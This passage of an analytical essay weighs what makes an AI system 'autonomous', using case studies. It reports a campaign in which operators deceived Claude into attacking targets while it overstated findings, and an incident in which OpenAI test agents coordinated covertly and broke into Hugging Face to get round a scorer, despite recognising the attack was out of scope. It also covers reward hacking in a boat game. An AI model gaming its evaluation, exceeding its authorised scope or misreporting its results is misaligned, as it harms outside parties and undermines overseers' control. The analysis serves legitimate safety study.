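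The operators chose the targets. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless in isolation. Claude then mapped networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. It needed a person's approval to move from looking for flaws to exploiting them. People also authorised the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and decided which data to take.

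Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing the exploit and using it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. The 80–90% figure measures Claude's share of the effort, not of the decisions, since the operator decided in those few minutes whether to attack that target at all.

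The estimate is also uncertain, because Anthropic inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of requests and says it can see only how people use Claude. If the operators spent weeks studying a target with other tools, Anthropic's records would not include that work, and the human share would be larger than 10–20%.

During the operation, Claude wrote exploits for the particular flaws it found and worked out by trial which passwords opened which systems. This is better evidence of adaptation than the operation's pace, which reached several actions per second. Anthropic argues that the pace proves the AI was working autonomously and not just assisting. The pace does show that nobody was typing the commands, but an ordinary vulnerability scanner sends requests at least as fast without adapting.

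### What the sceptics disputed

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that many security specialists doubted how autonomous the operation had been. One complaint in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders could use to check its account. The Stack also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused people in the industry of using the incident to win regulation that suits them. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models, which is a reason to want outside evidence but doesn't show which details are wrong.

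TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, asking why the models would give attackers what they want "90% of the time" when other users have so much more trouble. He seems to treat 90%, the share of the work that Claude did, as a success rate. Anthropic made no such claim, and it reported that most of the targets withstood the attacks and that Claude often failed.

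TechRadar adds that the operation needed people because AI "cannot 'think' for itself, it can only copy". This applies the understanding criterion, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because Curfew only copies and needs no people.

*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports other researchers' views that agents could not yet carry out tasks with many steps without human input, and that they automated attacks little better than decades-old hacking tools. The first claim was reasonable in 2025, but the runs on the British institute's hardest cyber range have since made it out of date. Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, but that doesn't settle whether Claude adapted, because an attacker with standard tools still has to decide where to use them.

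### Findings that the model invented

Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic calls this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* suggests that these errors might explain why so few of the break-ins succeeded. Good defences would also explain this, and nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations a team of human hackers would have got into.

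These false claims are the best evidence that Claude lacks understanding, since an agent that keeps track of a network should know whether a password has worked. But Claude may have had the right picture of the network and written a report that didn't match it, much as it described the school method of addition after using another. If it had the wrong picture, it would have gone on to waste time on the useless password. Anthropic doesn't say how often that happened.

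Anthropic's account also leaves it unclear how much of the record Claude kept. According to one passage, Claude maintained the context of an operation over several days. According to another, the group's own software tracked the state of the attack and combined the results of many sessions. If the software did most of this, the ability to follow a long attack belonged to the system the spies built rather than to the model.

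Claude's ignorance of the attack's real purpose is weaker evidence of a lack of understanding than it first seems. The operators had lied to it, and a newly hired penetration tester told the same lies could understand every machine on the network and still be wrong about who had ordered the attack.

The campaign was largely autonomous under the independence criterion if that means the amount of work the system did, but not if it means being able to move from one stage to the next without a person. XBOW needed nobody in the middle of an attack because its validators dealt with false claims, whereas the spies dealt with them by hand. The campaign meets the adaptation criterion, at least within each stage that people had approved. The evidence on understanding is mixed. The campaign fails the own-goals criterion because people picked the targets and told Claude what sort of information to look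 for.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program and one flaw in it, and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden string. The agents were told that no other method would count. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that the flaw can't be used this way in about 30–40% of the programs, so many of the agents had a task that nobody could complete.

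METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and two of its staff worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

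OpenAI's researchers wrote or chose the tasks and started the runs. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or approved any step of the attack, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a person. On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the others the next day.

By then the agents had little obvious reason to attack anyone, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to calculate the correct string for any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the string by a forbidden method. Most of what followed was an attempt to get around this scorer. METR analysed 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and found these reasons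 in their written reasoning, often several in the same agent.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
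| Helping other agents | 21 |

In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the string. Their mistake was reasonable, because the public version of ExploitGym does penalise answers that an agent first saw by an unintended route, as a commenter on the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* pointed out.

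### How reliable the account of the motive is

METR's team had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators say they had no time to check the table of motives carefully. They also couldn't run the research model themselves.

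OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove confidential details from the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside researchers looked only at the week from 7 to 13 July. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. But the investigation did not cover whether the agents had behaved this way before or how training had produced the behaviour.

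Written reasoning can also misdescribe how a model reached its decisions, but here the agents' behaviour supports the main finding. If their only goal had been to get the string, they would have had no reason to continue once they could calculate it. One of the main coordinators had also sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's computers and the programs in the test. When they found none, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack. That would be expected if the break-in was only a means to an end, but the coordinator's record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

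### A goal pursued in ways that nobody planned

The agents pass the adaptation criterion more clearly than XBOW or the espionage campaign. Their assigned route was closed, so they looked for another, which led them to a company unrelated to their tasks. As more agents arrived, some became coordinators and others took on narrow parts of the job. Some set up background programs to monitor shared problems. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

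The result looked rather like XBOW, which has a coordinator and specialised agents. XBOW's engineers had designed that arrangement, and the spies had built their own framework, but here the agents organised themselves. Ziegler had argued in March that systems built for long attacks could carry them out, and that the safety report's doubts applied to general-purpose AI. By July, models without a purpose-built hacking framework had assembled something similar during a test.

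Hundreds of agents took part, so the attack doesn't show that any one of them was particularly resilient. Several ruined their own runs with risky experiments, and others continued from what those agents had reported. The adaptation criterion should therefore be applied to the group, which nobody had intended to create.

The evidence of understanding is also stronger than in the other cases, though uneven. An agent that gives up a correct answer because a scorer might check how it got there needs some representation of how the scorer works. That representation was wrong, but the agents were still acting on a theory of the scorer. Some agents also tested their ideas. When their working environments kept resetting without warning, they first blamed a shortage of memory, then dropped this explanation once others reported resets without any shortage.

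Elsewhere the agents relied on surface cues or on each other. A few introduced digital signatures so that others could check who had sent an order. Some did check, but at least one seems to have accepted a message because it looked signed. Many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help with their task, hoping to find something interesting. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

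A usable version of the criterion would require understanding for decisions such as whether a machine lies inside the agreed test area. Richard Werner of the security company Trend Micro, writing in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, says that such an agent doesn't inherently know where the test ends and the real internet begins. But METR's evidence suggests that some agents understood the limit and crossed it anyway. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", and others called the attack out of scope or questioned its ethics. A few held back, including one that refused to take part, but most carried on.

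### Did the agents choose their own goals?

Most of what the agents did makes sense as a means to passing the test, a goal OpenAI had given them. They therefore fail the strict version of the own-goals criterion, as Mole does when it picks a printer. The ISO/IEC 22989 definition is easier to satisfy, because it is enough for a system to change its domain of use without help. Agents that were supposed to exploit one program and attacked a company instead seem to meet that definition.

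Some agents sacrificed their own chances of passing by agreeing to ruin their attempts so that the others could learn about the scorer. Those with little time left came under pressure to volunteer. One tried to delay its experiment for two hours, then decided to go ahead, reasoning that the information had "high value to many". That agent appears to have replaced the goal it was given with the good of the group.

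The evidence is consistent with a change of goals in some agents but doesn't establish one, because there are less dramatic explanations. Many of the volunteers had already seen the forbidden string and expected to fail whatever they did, so they had little to lose. One of them wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero". A researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, and they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. And the agent that first proposed one of these experiments cancelled its own version minutes before submitting, because the risk to its score seemed too high for the likely benefit.

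This case meets the independence criterion far better than any other. People set the original task, but the agents chose the victim, planned the attack and carried it out. Werner calls the attacker "a persistent, adaptive actor that happened not to be a person". He adds that its acting alone does not affect who is responsible, and that OpenAI has to answer for it. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the runs at any time, so even these agents might fall short of Mayoral-Vilches's top level.

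The safety report's statement was about what people had reported by early 2026, so the July attack makes it out of date but doesn't show that it was wrong at the time. The agents got into a real company's systems, spread through them and copied private data without anyone directing them. The attack began as a test, which doesn't change what the agents did but does mean that no criminal has yet been shown to have agents like these. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions.

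### The four verdicts compared

A signature scanner, used here as a baseline, needs no approvals once it starts, so it ranks above the espionage campaign on independence, since the campaign's operators had to approve each main stage. The campaign ranks higher on adaptation. Judgments about understanding are the least certain because nobody ran perturbation tests in any of these cases or published an examination of the models' activations while they worked.

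| System | Independence | Adaptation | Understanding | Own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature scanner | High: needs only a list of targets | No: compares each page with stored signatures | No | No |
| XBOW, 2025–26 | High during an attack: people choose targets and review reports | Yes, as a whole system on unfamiliar websites | Unclear: good at flaws with a simple check, doubtful where an application's purpose matters | No |
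| GTG-1002 campaign, 2025 | Partial: Claude did most of the work, but people approved the main stages | Yes, within each approved stage | Mixed: fitted exploits to particular flaws, but reported successes it hadn't had | No |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Very high: nobody chose the victim or approved the attack | Yes, most clearly as a group | Substantial but uneven: acted on a mistaken theory of the scorer, and often recognised that the attack was out of scope | No on the strict version, though some gave up their own chances for the group; probably yes under ISO/IEC 22989 |

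## What goes wrong when a system gets the wrong label?

Mayoral-Vilches's practical argument for a strict criterion is that buyers will watch a rigid tool less closely if it is called autonomous, and so miss its failures. This assumes that labels change how closely people supervise, and that rigid tools fail in situations their designers didn't prepare for. There is evidence for both assumptions, much of it from cars.

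### Names and attention

In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, giving them the names but not the makers. All five systems needed an attentive driver. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with at most 33% for any other name, including "Super Cruise", a system designed for hands-free driving.

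In a 2020 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 90 people learned about the same system under one of two invented names. The material was accurate for both groups, but it stressed the system's abilities for the "AutonoDrive" group and its limits for the "DriveAssist" group. The AutonoDrive group expected the car to handle more situations that were beyond its abilities, and felt more comfortable eating or using a phone while driving. Since the name and the emphasis changed together, the study can't separate their effects. Both studies also recorded what people said rather than how they drove.

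Older experiments measured behaviour. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simulated flying task, and gave some of them a computer that usually warned them when a gauge needed attention. These students responded to 59% of the events the computer missed, while students without a computer responded to 97% of the same events. When the computer gave wrong advice, the students who had it followed the advice about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) found that people caught about a third of an automated monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing.

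Neither result depended on a flattering name. People relaxed because the machine was usually right. This weakens the argument for a strict criterion, because a tool that fully deserves to be called autonomous will also usually be right, and people will stop watching it too.

Whether that matters depends on how often the tool fails. Suppose a rigid tool fails on 20 jobs in 1,000. A person who watches closely and catches 80% of the errors misses 4, while one who has been told the tool is autonomous and catches only 40% misses 12. With an adaptive tool that fails on 5 jobs in 1,000, the less attentive person misses 3. The misleading label does real harm in this example only because the rigid tool fails more often.

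### Autopilot

A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 fits both parts of the argument. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry turning across the highway. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had not designed the system to detect a lorry crossing the car's path. The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

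In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, finished a much larger investigation, of Tesla's Autopilot. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The regulator thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much, but nobody knows how many of them would have watched the road under a plainer name. Autopilot was much less rigid than Curfew, since it adjusted constantly to the traffic around it, but it still needed a watchful driver because it had dangerous gaps, whether or not one calls it adaptive.

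California's Department of Motor Vehicles took Tesla to an administrative court over its advertising. According to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025), the judge concluded that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. Tesla had also advertised trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the department adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold. It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect.

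Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and kept its licences, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It also sued to have the ruling reversed, arguing that the department never proved that consumers were confused (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*). The insurers' survey is relevant to that argument, but its respondents were told only the systems' names, while a Tesla owner has at least had the chance to read the manual.

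The department treated "autonomous" as a claim that nobody needs to supervise the car, which is how most buyers would take it. It didn't ask whether the cars adapted or understood the road. Tesla had already changed its other label to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", so drivers could at least see that they had to supervise. A security vendor could similarly label its product "a person must approve each exploit", which would be more informative to buyers than any definition of autonomy.

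### Other false claims about AI products

American authorities have brought similar cases against sellers of AI software. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had said the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that supposedly completed purchases by itself. They alleged that its automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines did the buying.

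Both cases were about whether the product worked independently, which investigators can check by counting how often people step in. The claims cheated investors, but the cases don't fit Mayoral-Vilches's worry about unsupervised machines very well, because the hidden workers were supervising the product, or doing its job, all along.

DoNotPay advertised its software as a "robot lawyer". In its case against the company, the Federal Trade Commission objected that DoNotPay had never tested whether the software's work matched a human lawyer's. The commission didn't have to decide whether the software understood the law, because a company that claims its product is as competent as a lawyer needs evidence for that claim.

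### The opposite mistake

Dismissing a capable system as pattern matching can be just as harmful. In late 2025, some researchers thought that coding agents were little better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. A bank that relied on this view might have assumed that only a skilled person could find a way through its network step by step, and that few such people would bother. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra was getting through a hardened test network for less than $200.

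The bank can make the same mistake about its own tools. If its staff think of Mole as a fancy scanner, they may leave the backup system's password where Mole can read it, since a scanner would never use it. People may therefore supervise an agent less when they underrate it, and Mayoral-Vilches expected the same result from overrating it.

The safe assumption about an agent's ability depends on the decision. When the bank relies on Mole to find flaws, it should assume that Mole misses some. When it assesses what Mole or an intruder's agent could damage, it should assume that the agent is very able. A strict criterion for autonomy encourages the first assumption and discourages the second, and a loose criterion does the reverse.

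### When a person decides but hardly judges

Most official definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude software that recommends targets for people to approve, even if those people give each approval little thought. The United States used such software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the war on Iran that it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

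One strike that day hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though several other counts are higher. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the military had classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but no one saw the note, and the computer systems involved did not share information.

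AI's role in this strike is still disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, and the retired general David Petraeus's belief that a person made the final decision. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators found that old intelligence, stale satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Maven included Anthropic's Claude at the time, but the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites reporting that this attack did not necessarily use Claude.

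None of this shows that somebody approved the target without thinking. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but planners can prepare an opening day's targets months ahead, and twenty people working in parallel round the clock would have almost half an hour for each. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators in practice have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review a target. He was describing these targeting systems in general, so his remark isn't evidence about what happened at Minab.

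If the reports are right, a better understanding of what a school is would not have helped, because the record listed the building as belonging to the navy. A person or a program could have prevented the strike by checking how old the record was. Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

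Human approval prevents errors only if the reviewer would reject a bad recommendation. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors let 2 through, and reviewers who catch 10% let 18 through, though both systems have a human in the loop. Commanders could test how well reviewers catch errors by planting false targets among the recommendations during exercises, as airports add fictional weapons to the X-ray images that security staff inspect. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

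### Acting alone and being fit to be left alone

"Autonomous" can mean that a system acts on its own, or that people can safely leave it to do so. An inspector can establish whether it acts on its own by watching it or reading its settings. Whether it is safe to leave alone is a judgment about a particular place, and depends on what the system could damage there, how soon anyone would notice, and whether they could undo the damage. Vendors can prove that a system acts on its own and let buyers infer that it is safe to leave alone.

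| System and setting | Acts on its own? | Adapts? | Fit to be left alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire sprinkler in an office | Yes | No | Yes: it has one simple job, and the worst mistake is a soaked office |
| Curfew in a warehouse of label printers | Yes | No | Yes: at worst, somebody has to reconnect a printer |
| Curfew after a vaccine freezer's controller joins the network | Yes | No | No: cutting off the controller could ruin the vaccines |
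| Mole on a copy of the bank's network | Yes | Yes | Probably: the bank can restore the copy |
| Mole on the live payroll server, with approvals set to automatic | Yes | Yes | Only with strong evidence that it seldom crashes servers |

Neither Curfew nor Mole changes between its two settings, so no criterion based only on the system could give the right answer in both.

Adaptation is still relevant to both questions. An agent that deals with unexpected obstacles can work longer without help, and it avoids the failure that makes Curfew useless when the warehouse renumbers its network. But the obstacles may include limits that people set on purpose. If a firewall blocks the way to the bank's trading system, Curfew stops, while Mole may look for a way round because it treats a safety barrier and a faulty lock alike, as obstacles to reaching its target.

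An adaptive system can also fail by pursuing its goal in a way its designers didn't intend. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program circled endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Similarly, a defensive agent told to reduce break-ins to the payroll server could succeed by permanently disconnecting it. OpenAI's agents made a more serious version of this mistake in July 2026, when they attacked another company largely to learn how a test was scored.

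Making such a system better at adapting gives it more ways to reach the wrong result. Understanding helps only if the system also acts on what it understands, and some of the July agents recognised that the attack was out of scope but carried on. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) points to a simpler danger, that an agent with less oversight has more room to misread what its user wants. An agent that stops to ask when its instructions are unclear is better suited to working unsupervised, although each question makes it less autonomous by the independence criterion.

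### Should defensive AI wait for approval?

The best reason to let defensive software act without approval is speed. The security company CrowdStrike found that in 2024 criminals took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine they broke into to another. The fastest took 51 seconds, which is too little time for someone to read and judge an alert.

The main argument against letting a defensive agent act without human review is the number of false alarms. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 alerts a month, of which 10 are real attacks. Its agent recognises all 10, but would also disconnect a machine for 1% of the harmless alerts, or about 100 machines. Assume that a human reviewer would catch every false alarm but take half an hour to review each decision. In that time, half the real attacks would spread, each doing another $100,000 of damage.

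| What a wrong disconnection costs | Agent acts at once | Agent waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| $500 (an employee's laptop) | $50,000 a month | $500,000 a month |
| $5,000 (a branch office's server) | $500,000 a month | $500,000 a month |
| $20,000 (part of the payment system) | $2,000,000 a month | $500,000 a month |

So the bank should let the agent disconnect laptops by itself but make it ask before acting on the payment system. The estimate makes waiting for approval look better than it is, because a tired reviewer will approve some of the false alarms, as Skitka's students did.

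Intruders can also cause false alarms deliberately. If they learn how to make 1,000 laptops look infected, the agent will do $500,000 of damage by disconnecting them, and the advantage of acting at once disappears. The bank could limit this by letting the agent disconnect at most ten machines an hour without human approval. The bank also needs a way to reverse the agent's actions quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, not a decision by an AI, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The incident shows how much damage a trusted defensive program can do when it acts on many machines at once.

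The bank can do all of these calculations without knowing whether the agent understands what an attack is, but it needs the agent's error rates on the bank's network, including when somebody is trying to fool the agent.

### How much autonomy people give agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some of the best figures on how people supervise agents. It treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment rather than of a model, shaped by the model's behaviour, the user's habits and the product's design. Most of the results come from the programming agent Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026.

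| Measure | Result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months | People set larger tasks |
| Sessions where Claude needs no approvals | About 20% for newer users, over 40% by 750 sessions | Users who disliked the results had left |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | Experienced users attempt harder tasks |
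| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | Fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December | Staff learned to write better instructions |

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the longest turns are a small minority of use. Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions in advance but interrupt it more. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work. This is plausible, and it would mean they are not simply trusting the agent too much. But nobody planted errors to test whether users interrupted at the right moments. Skitka and her colleagues could measure over-trust because they knew which of the computer's warnings were wrong, whereas researchers studying ordinary use have no such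 record of the agent's mistakes.

In the study, Claude also scored nearly a million actions by the company's business customers from 1 to 10, for autonomy and for risk. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Agents that act alone are therefore often doing things that carry little risk. The scores are Claude's rough judgments, and some of the riskiest actions were probably tests.

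Anthropic argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the experiments on over-trust support its argument, since people who approve hundreds of harmless steps are likely to stop reading them. Anthropic's figures also suggest that laws could require approval just for irreversible actions. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, so a firm whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would have about 80 to approve, few enough for someone to read each one carefully.
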